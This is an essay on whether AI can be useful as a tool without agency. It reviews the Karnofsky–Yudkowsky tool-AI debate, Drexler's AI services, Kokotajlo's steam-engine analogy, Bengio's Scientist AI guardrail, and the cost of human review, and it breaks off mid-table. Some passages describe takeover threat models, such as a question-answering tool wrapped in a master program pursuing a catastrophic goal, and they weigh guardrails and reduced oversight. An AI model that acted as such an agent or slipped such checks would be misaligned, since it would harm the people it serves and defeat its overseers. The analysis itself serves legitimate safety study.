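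Two commenters on Herd's essay disagree about whether language models have agency, partly because they mean different things by the word. One had nearly accepted that tools turn into agents, but changed his mind because language models showed so little agency for their intelligence. He said they react to a prompt and then go silent, and don't try to change the world to their liking. The other replied that they have an enormous amount of agency, since people connected one to a computer's command line within weeks of its release in June 2020 and tried to make it run by itself. The first commenter meant having wants, while the second meant being able to plan and act when someone supplies the means. An employer who needs a program fixed will care mainly about that ability, but the absence of wants matters more to someone who fears a takeover.

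### Who is responsible, and what governments should regulate

Each comparison suggests who should pay when AI does harm and what kind of regulation would suit it. The table lists the most natural suggestions, which are not statements of current law.

| Comparison | Who answers for harm | What governments might regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | The user, or the maker if the knife was defective | Product quality and criminal misuse |
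| Worker | The employer | Training and supervision |
| Mercenary | Whoever hired him, and the mercenary himself | Who may hire one, and for what |
| Electricity | The supplier or the maker of the appliance | Wiring standards, inspection and fair access |
| Fire | Whoever lit it or failed to contain it | Building materials, and where people may light fires |
| Market or bureaucracy | The people and institutions that run it | Ownership, competition and rights of appeal |

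A Canadian case shows that a court may have little need for these analogies. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal, the airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. In its 2024 decision, the tribunal described this defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so it didn't have to decide how much agency a chatbot has. An airline would normally also be liable if an employee at the desk made the same mistake, although an employee has far more agency than a web page.

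Harari's main question at Davos was whether countries should recognise AI systems as legal persons, which can own property and sue. He accepted that AIs are not people, and said they have neither bodies nor minds. But the law already treats corporations as persons, and some countries have extended the status to rivers or gods. He argued that human executives or trustees have until now made the decisions for these legal persons, but that an AI could soon manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company without them. If one country recognised millions of AIs as persons, others would have to decide whether to let in companies run by those AIs.

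This is a good reason to decide the question early, but a system's ability to make decisions doesn't settle it. Legal personhood would also change who pays for harm. A court can make a corporation pay damages because the corporation has assets. If an AI had no assets, making it liable in place of the company that deployed it would free the company from paying and leave the victim without compensation.

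The choice between "normal" and "exceptional" is also a weak guide to regulation, because a technology can be normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still need new institutions. According to an Aalborg University course page on AI governance, Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is normal, and may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, and their guide applies this to diffuse problems as well as catastrophes. Nuclear power has no agency, yet governments created new national regulators and an international agency for it, because a reactor accident could be very large and reactor materials could help a country build bombs.

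### How metaphors affect opinion

Although comparisons prove little, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *AI is Like…* (2023) that they influence policy at several stages, from the questions researchers ask to the way judges apply old laws to new products. He lists 55 analogies for AI and discusses what some of them imply for policy. He also describes disputes about internet law in which the choice of analogy affected the outcome. For example, a judge who thinks of a website as a newspaper rather than a telephone line will expect its owner to answer for what appears on it. Such cases make the influence plausible, though a judge may also choose an analogy to fit a decision she has already reached.

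*From Tools to Thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to describe AI with a metaphor, and collected more than 12,000 responses over 12 months. The researchers grouped the responses into 20 dominant metaphors and used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each one made AI seem. Over the year, the human-likeness score rose by 34 percent and the warmth score by 41 percent. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18 percent in how willing they were to adopt it.

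These associations are substantial for answers to a single open question. But they don't show that metaphors cause trust, because someone who already trusts AI is more likely to call it a friend than a thief. To test whether metaphors affect trust, researchers have to assign them to participants.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether metaphors affect people's views on crime in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. The statistics were the same for everyone, but some people read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it. Nearly three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed more policing or punishment, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor.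 A single word probably has a small effect at most, and it may disappear when people know a subject well or have strong political views about it. Harari spoke for much longer than a sentence, so his audience may have been more affected, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

### When an analogy supports a forecast

A comparison can persuade people without being evidence. It supports a forecast only if the feature that produced the result in the old case is also present in the new one, and nothing else in the new case cancels its effect.

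One forecast is that AI will spread slowly because electric motors did. The comparison supports that forecast for a hospital that wants AI to read scans. The hospital faces a problem similar to the factory owners', since it has to retrain its staff, connect old computer systems and decide who checks the results. The comparison doesn't support the forecast for a woman who wants to translate a letter from her grandmother, because she only needs her phone. A forecast for AI in general therefore has to estimate how much of its value comes from each kind of use.

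In Harari's story, Vortigern's mercenaries could take over because they wanted land, had weapons and could cooperate against a divided kingdom. The comparison with AI depends on whether AI systems meet similar conditions. A system with no aim apart from the one its user gave it lacks the mercenaries' kind of motive. A system that does have another aim, but runs on a computer its owner can switch off, may lack an equivalent of their weapons. The story is much more useful for identifying conditions to check than as evidence that AI meets any of them.

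These comparisons can more easily support the claim that a technology without agency is useful than the claim that it is as useful as one with agency. Route planners and search engines already give useful answers while people do the rest of the task. Showing that agency would add nothing would require cases where people had tried both kinds of system.

### Reference class tennis

The best-known dispute about this kind of reasoning took place in 2012 between Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps, which suggests a route while a person does the driving.

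Karnofsky and Yudkowsky tested the idea on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that nobody could run on a real computer. AIXI uses an enormous range of possible programs to predict what it will observe. Karnofsky sketched how one might turn it into a tool that shows people its predictions. Yudkowsky objected that the programs predict only AIXI's inputs. One program might represent the world as atoms and another in a form that no human would recognise. People reading the output would learn only what AIXI predicted it would observe next, so they couldn't simply ask it for a plan to cure a disease and check that the plan would work.

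Karnofsky granted that these problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but said ordinary software developers had solved similar ones many times. Google Maps also has limited inputs and doesn't work the way its users think, he argued, yet people understand its directions. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was nowhere near as complex as a human brain. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and he said it would be much harder to explain one of its predictions than a route from Google Maps.

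Yudkowsky worried that the discussion was turning into what he called reference class tennis. A reference class is a group of past cases that someone uses to predict a new one. He gave three marks of the bad version:

1. There are many possible reference classes, and each person has a different favourite.
2. The new thing is obviously less like the members of the class than they are like one another, if they form a natural group at all.
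3. The person who cites the class does so in a way that attempts to shut down further argument, as if the new case must turn out like the others.

His example was an argument he attributed to Socrates, that souls must be immortal because the sun reappears the day after it sets. Karnofsky answered that they disagreed about how to reason from reference classes and how useful such reasoning could be. He found it plausible that advanced AI would need a very different approach from normal software, but asked how the approach would differ and why that would make the tool approach fail. He suspected that the Netflix Prize team did have ways to understand their program's recommendations, and asked for examples of existing software that people couldn't develop as a tool.

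This was a fair request. Yudkowsky's marks describe a bad way to argue, but an analogy can have the first two and still be informative. Doctors disagree about which earlier patients a new patient resembles, but they would be foolish to ignore all of them. Karnofsky's use of Google Maps also avoids the third mark, since he offered it as an example of a planner that leaves the action to people and then discussed where it might fail. One example is enough to show that this arrangement is possible, but it would take more to show that it still works when the plans are too complicated for anyone to check.

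The first mark fits the public debate well. Pichai compares AI to fire, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, Harari compares it to mercenaries, and Huang compares it to both a chauffeur and a microwave oven. The second mark is harder to apply, because fire and the internet are not much like each other. They belong together in the argument from older technologies only because neither has agency. Anyone who puts advanced AI in that group must already have decided that it won't have agency either.

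### Engines that move themselves

The car usually appears in these debates as a technology without agency. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reversed the comparison in his response to a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might seek power. Carlsmith considered systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand the wider situation well enough to see what they would gain from power over it. He put the probability that people would have strong incentives to build such systems at 80 percent, assuming they were possible and affordable.

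The other 20 percent came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful for many of the tasks, even those that seem to demand both. Collections of specialised systems might do those tasks instead, much as Eric Drexler has proposed. Carlsmith expected systems without this kind of agency to have a key role in the economy either way, but in the 20 percent case they would be almost the only kind that mattered. He also warned against relying too much on the intuition that "of course task X requires Y". In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, although many people had once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play at the highest level.

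Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine the same doubts in the early days of steam, when engines pumped water out of mines and were too heavy and weak to move themselves. A cautious observer might have written that this was partly a limit of current engineering, but might also be a clue about which engines would matter economically. Perhaps nobody would need an engine that could move, since cables or conveyor belts could carry the goods. That observer would have been badly wrong. In this comparison, the stationary engine stands for a tool AI and a self-propelled vehicle stands for an agent.

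Kokotajlo suggested several further parallels, while admitting that he might be seeing patterns that weren't there. Just as a lorry moves its cargo by moving itself, an agent may pursue its goal by first increasing its own capabilities. Lorries are also general-purpose. For almost any single route, engineers could build something better, such as a very fast conveyor belt, but lorries from one factory can use existing roads to serve nearly every route. An agent might likewise be worse than a specialised tool at most tasks and still be the cheaper choice, because its developers only have to build it once.

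The argument about lorries is based on the cost of building a separate solution for every job. That cost matters, and it could well apply to AI too. A company with 10,000 small, varied tasks may not want to commission 10,000 programs. However, a general system avoids this cost, and a system can be general without acting. For example, developers build a chat model once, and it can give advice on any subject.

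The history of engines doesn't favour movement as clearly as the comparison suggests. Vehicles became enormously valuable, but stationary engines did too, and power stations still generate much of the world's electricity with fixed steam turbines. So even if the comparison is right, it supports the claim that agents will be worth building but doesn't show that tools will be worth little. Moving under its own power also doesn't give an ordinary lorry agency, because the driver still decides where to go. Either side can therefore use the lorry as an example, depending on whether they focus on its ability to move or its need for a driver.

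A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, thought that Kokotajlo had underestimated hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it has happened. Everyone now knows that cars are useful, which makes it hard to judge what a careful person should have believed in advance. In Kokotajlo's second example, someone in 1950 doubts that powerful, portable computers will be useful in war. The commenter argued that this doubt was reasonable, because armies could have kept their computers in one central place and sent the results wherever they needed them. Kokotajlo conceded that he shouldn't have included the word "portable".

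The commenter also noted that Carlsmith's own estimate implies there will be cases like the car, where a technology succeeds despite such doubts. If doubts this strong have a 20 percent chance of being right, they should be wrong about 80 percent of the time.

One success is weak evidence. Suppose Carlsmith thinks such doubts are mistaken 80 percent of the time, and someone more confident thinks they are mistaken 95 percent of the time. If they pick one past technology at random and find that the doubts were mistaken, the result favours the more confident view by a ratio of only 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If they pick the car because they already know it succeeded, the result favours neither view, because they were certain to find a success. But suppose they choose 20 technologies without knowing the outcomes, then find that all 20 succeeded. If the cases are independent, the chance of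 this is about 36 percent on the confident view and 1.2 percent on Carlsmith's, a ratio of roughly 31 to 1. History could therefore settle much of the disagreement if someone chose the cases fairly.

Kokotajlo listed cases where the intuition that X requires Y had been right. Self-driving cars do need to find routes and recognise images, automated warehouses ended up with mobile robots, though conveyor belts might have worked, and cruise missiles fly without a person steering them. Because he chose these cases to show that such intuitions are sometimes right, they can't show how often. He also thought the famous failures make people seem wrong more often than they are, because people tend to become interested in a task when a shortcut to it is already in sight. The commenter accepted this for art and the board game Go, but not for chess or the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass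 for a person in conversation. People considered chess and the Turing test important long before anyone knew how to approach them, so the shortcuts found there are better evidence that the intuitions are unreliable.

In the end Kokotajlo agreed that the comparison with cars was defensive. He had meant it to show that a person could reasonably be more than 90 percent confident despite doubts like Carlsmith's, and he accepted that he still needed positive arguments for being so confident about AI. He conceded that this part of the argument "has no force" for anyone who didn't share his intuition about what people should have predicted in the age of steam. He wondered whether he should have chosen a future technology that everyone already expects to be useful, since nobody can have hindsight about it. He also argued, without relying on engines, that some of the tasks people want AI to do consist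 of making a plan and carrying it out.

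## The case that advanced AI can be useful as a tool

Kokotajlo conceded that the analogy with steam engines couldn't prove that useful AI must plan and act. Analogies with fire and the internet can't prove that AI can be useful without acting either, so the best arguments for that view describe how such an AI would work. Karnofsky would let the AI plan and leave the action to people. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, would divide the work among many specialised services. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would build a system that explains and predicts but has no aims of its own.

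### Google Maps and the last line of the program

Karnofsky made his case in 2012 as part of a critique of the Singularity Institute. A LessWrong post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on things such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program isn't trying to get her to take any particular road, so it has no reason to trick her.

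Karnofsky then generalised from this example, arguing that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well.

Karnofsky had already sketched such a program in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, which the two agreed to publish (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. It goes through the possible actions one at a time, predicts what each would lead to, scores the result, and stores the best action so far. In symbols, it looks for the action a that maximises U(f(a, D)), where D is the data, f predicts the outcome of the action, and U scores that outcome. The last line reports the best action.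 Karnofsky thought that only f would need to exceed the abilities of the people and computers of the time. If a programmer changed the last line from "report" to "execute", the same program would be an agent.

The argument assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky thought this was possible in nearly all modern software. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

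Yudkowsky replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most software acts without first showing its plans to a person or getting permission. This is how computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move and trading programs place orders. He argued that people overestimate the share of software that makes suggestions because that is the kind they see.

These examples refute Karnofsky's claim that software usually works as a tool, but not his claim that it could. A car's stability control could display the words "brake the left rear wheel" instead of braking it. The driver wouldn't have time to read the message and respond, but the calculation would be separate from the action.

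Some systems, though, may not produce a plan that can be separated from their actions. Suppose a neural network has learned to turn camera images directly into movements of a steering wheel. An engineer can disconnect it from the wheel and print its output, which might be a series of instructions such as "three degrees left" and "two degrees left". She won't find a route or a list of alternatives, because the network may never have compared any. People can therefore always intercept a system's output before it takes effect, but there may be no plan for them to inspect. Karnofsky suspected that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any, though he said he wasn't highly confident of this.

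A planner may also lack the facts it needs. A doctor often can't choose a treatment until she has seen blood test results, and ordering the test is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and, if more would help, explains what to collect and why. Programmers could also allow it a few safe actions, such as looking things up online, and stop reviewing steps that had proved reliable. This is sensible, but each review they drop makes the system a little more of an agent.

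### How easily a tool becomes an agent

Tallinn pointed out that someone could attach a tool to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool would only answer questions, but the two together would be an agent with a terrible goal. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be easy to build. Tallinn's master program closely resembles what developers now call a scaffold.

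A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, notes that if planning can always be separated from both displaying and executing the plan, then swapping one instruction for the other turns any tool into an agent and any agent into a tool. Karnofsky's tool relies on the same premise, so it would be easy to convert into an agent.

Karnofsky thought people wouldn't connect a tool to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. But people connected a language model to a command line within weeks of its release in 2020, although that model was too weak to do much damage.

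### Plans that are too complicated to check

Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that people may not be able to understand what the tool displays. Suppose Deep Blue displays a warning that a player will lose unless he moves a pawn, and the player asks why. The true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program has scored by a formula. The player can't read it, so he has to trust the advice without understanding the reasons for it. Yudkowsky thought the same would happen if a planning program produced a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer.

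Stuart Armstrong raised a related problem in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A highly effective plan would consist of many specific steps, such as implementing a particular algorithm, funding a particular laboratory and sending a particular email to a politician. Anyone comparing two such plans would depend on how well the tool summarises them.

Karnofsky answers that programmers can design the display to be easy to understand, as they did with the route map. In his sketch, the last line of the program breaks the recommended action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The user can then add a constraint and ask again. For example, if a city council wanted fewer road deaths and the program recommended new speed limits, the display might show the first-year cost, the expected number of deaths after five years, and how both would change if half of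 all drivers ignored the limits. A councillor could see, without following the calculation, that the plan depends on drivers obeying the limits.

Presenting answers clearly is harder for a general tool than for Google Maps. Google's programmers knew in advance that every answer would be a route, so they could decide once to show it on a map. A general tool would have to find a clear way to present answers that its programmers never anticipated. Yudkowsky also argued that to make itself understood, a program would have to model what the user believes and choose explanations by their effect on her, which creates new ways for the advice to do harm.

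However, people don't always need to understand a plan to benefit from it, partly because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Yudkowsky himself writes that it took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. But a child can check a 20-move solution by making the moves. She can't tell whether a shorter one exists, but she seldom needs to know.

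People also rely on track records. Patients take drugs that neither they nor their doctors fully understand, because the drugs worked in trials. Most drivers follow the route Google Maps suggests without looking at the others, and it is still useful because it gets them to their destination.

The objection is strongest for complicated plans that nobody can try out on a small scale and that people will carry out only once, such as a plan to end a war. A government couldn't check the tool's reasoning, and it would have few earlier wars in which to see whether the tool's advice had worked, so it might reasonably ignore an excellent plan.

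### Why Karnofsky became less confident

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to charities and researchers. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how his views on tools changed.

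One reason was technical. Karnofsky now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an effective agent much easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. He also thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system had reached its answer. In 2012 he had considered both problems possible but unlikely. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but thought it more likely than before to prove infeasible.

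The other reason was that Karnofsky had changed his mind about what experts thought. He had wondered why so few AI researchers shared the Singularity Institute's worries, and had guessed that they had something like the distinction between tools and agents in mind. But when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher criticise it on those grounds, and he concluded that most of them hadn't thought much about the subject. This was a good reason to stop relying on their silence, but their not having thought about the subject is little evidence against building tools.

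The technical reason is stronger, though later events support only half of it. The chat models that became popular after 2022 had learned most of what they knew by predicting text, and they answered questions without acting. So a general, very capable system of roughly the kind Karnofsky had imagined arrived before agents that worked well. His fear about transparency has held up better. Engineers still can't reliably tell from a large model's internal calculations why it gave a particular answer, and the reasons in its output may not be the ones that produced the answer.

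### Many services instead of one agent

Karnofsky's tool is still a single system that can plan almost anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that anyone needs such a system. His model, comprehensive AI services, describes AI systems by the tasks they perform as services. These services would eventually cover nearly everything, including developing new services. Someone with an unfamiliar problem would then order a new service instead of relying on one agent that could handle every task.

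In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of the report, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains the idea by comparing bodies to machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could do better at each by building a separate car, crane and gun. Evolution also had to fit writing, inventing and planning into one mind, along with goals and drives, and engineers needn't copy that either. A superhuman translation service would translate extremely well without wanting to get better at it.

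Large tasks require a combination of services. Drexler argues that demanding design work consists of distinct subtasks, none of which resembles the work of an agent. Suppose a town wants a bridge. One service turns the council's wishes into engineering requirements, and another proposes designs. Others simulate each design in a flood, estimate its cost, and check the other services' work for mistakes. The council receives three designs with their costs and risks. It decides whether a cycle path is worth another $2 million, and builders put up the bridge.

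Drexler regards human oversight in such work as a source of value rather than an obstacle. This is plausible, because only the people of the town can say how much they care about a cycle path. The delay is also small, since two weeks of argument in the council add about 1 percent if the bridge takes four years to design and build. For similar reasons, Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A council makes few such decisions, and each one matters a lot.

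But someone or something has to pass the results from one service to the next. A person doing this may become the slowest part of the process. A program doing it would have a fair amount of agency, since it has to detect that a design failed in the flood simulation, request a better one, and continue until one passes.

Drexler can accept this, because he treats agents as one class of service. But he denies that a collection of services amounts to a single agent pursuing one aim in all its work. The program that coordinates the bridge design, for example, can stop when the council has its three options. He thinks people can get the benefits of general AI without giving any one system broad and lasting aims, which is a more modest position than saying AI needs no agency.

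### Tasks with few past examples

A translation service can learn from millions of translated sentences, but nobody has millions of examples of how to defend a country against a nuclear attack, the case Slate Star Codex uses to test the model. People faced with such a task rely on common sense, which they have because they know something about thousands of other subjects, so a service that had learned only one subject wouldn't have it.

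According to the review, Drexler agrees that some services will need general knowledge that training on the task can't supply. They may need a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to reason across many fields and learn as they go. He accepts that this might require designs unlike any that existed in 2019, but maintains that the result would still be a service and wouldn't have to be an agent.

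This answer weakens much of the comparison with machines, since a service that understands most of the world and can learn the rest is more like the whole human body than like a crane. But it is still consistent with the claim that AI can be useful without agency. An experienced adviser may know about law, money and human nature and still leave every decision to her client. Carlsmith's warning about the intuition that "of course task X requires Y" applies here too, since a task can require broad knowledge without requiring the AI to act. Rare tasks are a problem for specialised AI, and only indirectly for AI that gives advice.

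### One language model, many jobs

In 2019 Alexander pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate systems, and he saw no reason to write one program that did both jobs. He added that nobody would be able to ask a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. Today the same language model can translate a contract, explain a tax form, repair a program and draft a campaign speech. It will also produce a rocket design on request, though the design might not work.

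A language model can combine different skills without the compromises needed to combine a car and a crane. A crane has to be heavy so that it doesn't tip over, and a car has to be light enough to move efficiently, so a machine designed to be both would be bad at both. Knowing French doesn't interfere with knowing tax law in this way, and it often helps, because general skill with language is useful for both. Like Kokotajlo's lorries, one large model can do many jobs, so developers don't have to build something new for each. Drexler wrote that broad capabilities are best built by combining well-focused ones, but language models are evidence against this.

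They are much weaker evidence against the rest of Drexler's model. He defines a service by what it does, regardless of how it works internally, and argues that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task. For example, a company can use a language model as a translator that receives one document, returns one translation and keeps nothing afterwards. Another company can use the same model to check invoices. The translator and the invoice checker are separate services in Drexler's sense, even though they run on the same model.

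The limits on a tool built from a general AI model come from a different source than those on earlier tools. A crane can't fight because nobody built it with a weapon, while a translation service built on a general model stays within its task because of its instructions and the few systems it can access. Those limits can be effective, but someone can remove them just by rewriting the instructions or connecting the model to other systems.

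### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants the limits to come from how a system learns. LessWrong's *Tool AI* page lists two posts from May 2023 that respond to his arguments, one of which summarises him as arguing for tool AI and for a ban on "executive-AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, sets out a fuller design called Scientist AI. It is meant to explain the world from observations, whereas today's chat models learn to imitate and please people.

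The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions. Ideally it would consult all of them and weight each one's answer by how likely that theory is:

P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose that workers in an office keep falling ill, that the world model gives a 70 percent probability to contaminated water and 30 percent to mould in the ventilation, and that the manager asks whether new water pipes would end the illness. Suppose also that new pipes have a 90 percent chance of working if the water is to blame and a 10 percent chance if the mould is. The inference machine weights each chance by the probability of that cause and calculates 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10, or 66 percent. A system that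 considered only the most likely cause would have given 90 percent, and the manager might have spent the whole budget on pipes.

The same calculation could serve as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions. For example, an AI agent running the building might propose turning the ventilation up to full power. If the water is to blame, the chance that this makes people sicker is 0.1 percent. If there is mould in the vents, it is 20 percent. The weighted average is about 6 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would block the action. A guardrail based only on the most likely theory would have allowed it.

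No computer could evaluate every possible theory about the world, so a real system would have to work with a sample and use neural networks to approximate the rest. If the sample leaves out the true theory, the system may be confident in a wrong answer. Keeping many theories also takes more computing than keeping one, so Scientist AI may be less capable than an agent that uses the same amount of computing.

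Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn. He told the *Guardian* that it would first try to demonstrate the method using openly available models. It could then ask governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. He also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. If so, a company that wants to run a leading agent safely would have to pay for a second system of similar ability.

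The mathematics behind the guardrail predates LawZero. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. They search for a theory that is both plausible and cautious, and use its estimate instead of the average. In the office example, this would mean treating the risk as 20 percent rather than 6. They proved that such limits hold under certain assumptions, and listed the open problems in turning these theorems into a practical guardrail. A cautious guardrail also reduces usefulness, because it will sometimes block harmless actions.

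### Agents built around an answering system

Critics of Scientist AI object that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. They argue that people can easily build an agent around a system that only answers questions, and may do so by accident once its answers regularly lead to actions. They also expect that a system good enough to predict what agents do will have learned how agents get what they want. Some critics find the general direction promising but doubt that the safeguards would hold if the system became much more capable than people.

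Suppose a shop owner asks Scientist AI every morning which supplier order would be most profitable, and a clerk always places that order. Scientist AI only answers questions, but the shop as a whole pursues a goal, tracks its stock, plans and acts. The clerk does nothing that a ten-line program couldn't do, so the owner may one day replace him with one.

Bengio and colleagues have a fair reply to the objection that the line between tools and agents isn't sharp, because they also treat agency as a matter of degree. In their view, agency depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its means of affecting the world. They want to keep the intelligence and reduce the other two as far as they can. They also offer the guardrail as protection against agents that others build despite the risks.

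That doesn't stop the shop owner from writing her ten-line program. It gives her a way to check the orders before they go out, if she chooses to. But the example also supports Bengio's case in one respect, because while the clerk still has his job, the owner gets nearly everything an agent could give her, and it takes a few minutes of his time each morning.

### What a tool needs in order to match an agent

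The shop example works because the valuable part of the task is deciding what to order. Karnofsky's tool would match an agent on any task like this, provided that people can judge its plans well enough to use them and can carry them out without much effort or expense. A surgeon who is unsure of a diagnosis may need only the answer, but even an excellent description of an operation is of little use to a patient in a village without a surgeon. Karnofsky also has to assume that developers can build a planner as good as the one inside an agent, which he came to doubt.

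Drexler's model works only if large tasks can be divided into pieces that fit together without constant supervision. Engineers have long split the work on bridges among specialists, but a negotiation is hard to divide because each remark depends on how the other side took the last one, and the speaker has to keep the overall aim in mind. Drexler could use an agent with a limited task for the negotiation. But then his services would match what a general agent can do partly because some of them were agents, so his model is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can do without agency.

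For Bengio, the comparison depends on how accurate the predictions are for their cost, and on how much of what people want is knowledge. Predictions suit drug research well. A chemist with 1,000 candidate molecules wants to know which ten to test, and since the tests take months, it hardly matters that she has to read the answer and order the chemicals herself. Predictions help less when a man needs to fly home tonight, because he still has to book a seat even if he knows which flight will sell out first.

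## Tasks that consist of acting, and the cost of keeping a person in the loop

Someone who needs to fly home tonight can book a seat in about five minutes, so an AI that only finds the right flight has done most of the job. When an airline has to rebook 3,000 passengers after a storm, the AI's advice may be just as good, but acting on it takes much more work. At five minutes per booking, one clerk would need 250 hours, and the seats would be gone long before the clerk finished.

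In its economic half, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people usually want the action, and that leaving it to a person is often very expensive. (The essay's other half claims that acting makes AI more intelligent.)

### Getting to work and being driven to work

Gwern writes that when a stock will be a good buy for only a few microseconds, people want the money from trading it, not advice about it. Kokotajlo likewise thought that some tasks require an agent by definition, such as gathering data, learning a general model of the world from it, using the model to plan how to achieve something, and carrying out the plan.

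This is correct, but it settles less than it seems to, because people can describe most tasks in two ways. A woman with a car and a route planner can do the task "get me to work" herself, but if the task is "drive me to work", she needs a driver, because that description makes agency part of the task. How much extra she would pay for a driver depends on how much trouble the driving is. On a 40-minute commute, working out the route takes seconds, so good directions leave her with nearly all the work.

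Some things people want don't require an action. Gwern's list includes finding a particular personal photo, but a program that searches a user's pictures and displays the right one does this as a tool. In other cases, people want to do the work themselves. A couple wondering whether they can afford a house might spend an hour changing the numbers in a spreadsheet, because that is how they find out what they are willing to give up.

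When people do want the result without the work, speed or volume may rule out having a person approve each step. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second. An email company may block millions of spam messages an hour, and it couldn't hire enough people to read them all. Both examples show that some tasks need a system that acts without waiting for approval, but neither the airbag nor the spam filter does as much planning as Kokotajlo's example requires.

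### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose a fraction p of the total time goes on one part, and that part becomes s times as fast. Then the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and the factor approaches 1/(1 − p). So eliminating a step that takes 10 percent of the time multiplies output by 1/0.9, a gain of about 11 percent. (Gwern rounds this to 10.)

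Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within a fraction of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program could make the trading more than twice as fast. The overseer would actually account for almost all of the delay, because a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to something on a screen, while the fastest programs respond in millionths of a second.

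Trading firms therefore put people in charge of the limits instead of the trades. Someone decides in advance how large an order the program may place, and an automatic check blocks anything larger. Within those limits the program is designed to act on its own, and this can fail badly. In 2012 a mistake in installing new software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, before its staff worked out what was wrong.

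Most work is much slower than trading, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes of work and 50 minutes of review. If AI makes the work instant, the task still takes 50 minutes, so it is only twice as fast, and any further gain in speed has to come from reducing review. If the reviewer checks only one output in five, the average falls to ten minutes per output, a tenth of the original time.

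### What a missed mistake costs

People review outputs because some contain mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of outputs contain an error that review would catch. Skipping four reviews in five saves an average of 40 minutes per output, but it lets through 1.6 errors per 100 outputs (0.8 × 2 percent). This saves time overall only if an uncaught error creates, on average, less than 2,500 minutes (40 ÷ 0.016), or about 42 hours, of extra work.

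The table gives the average cost per output, in minutes, of review and uncaught errors together.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Review everything | Review one in five | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 minutes | 50 | 18 | 10 |
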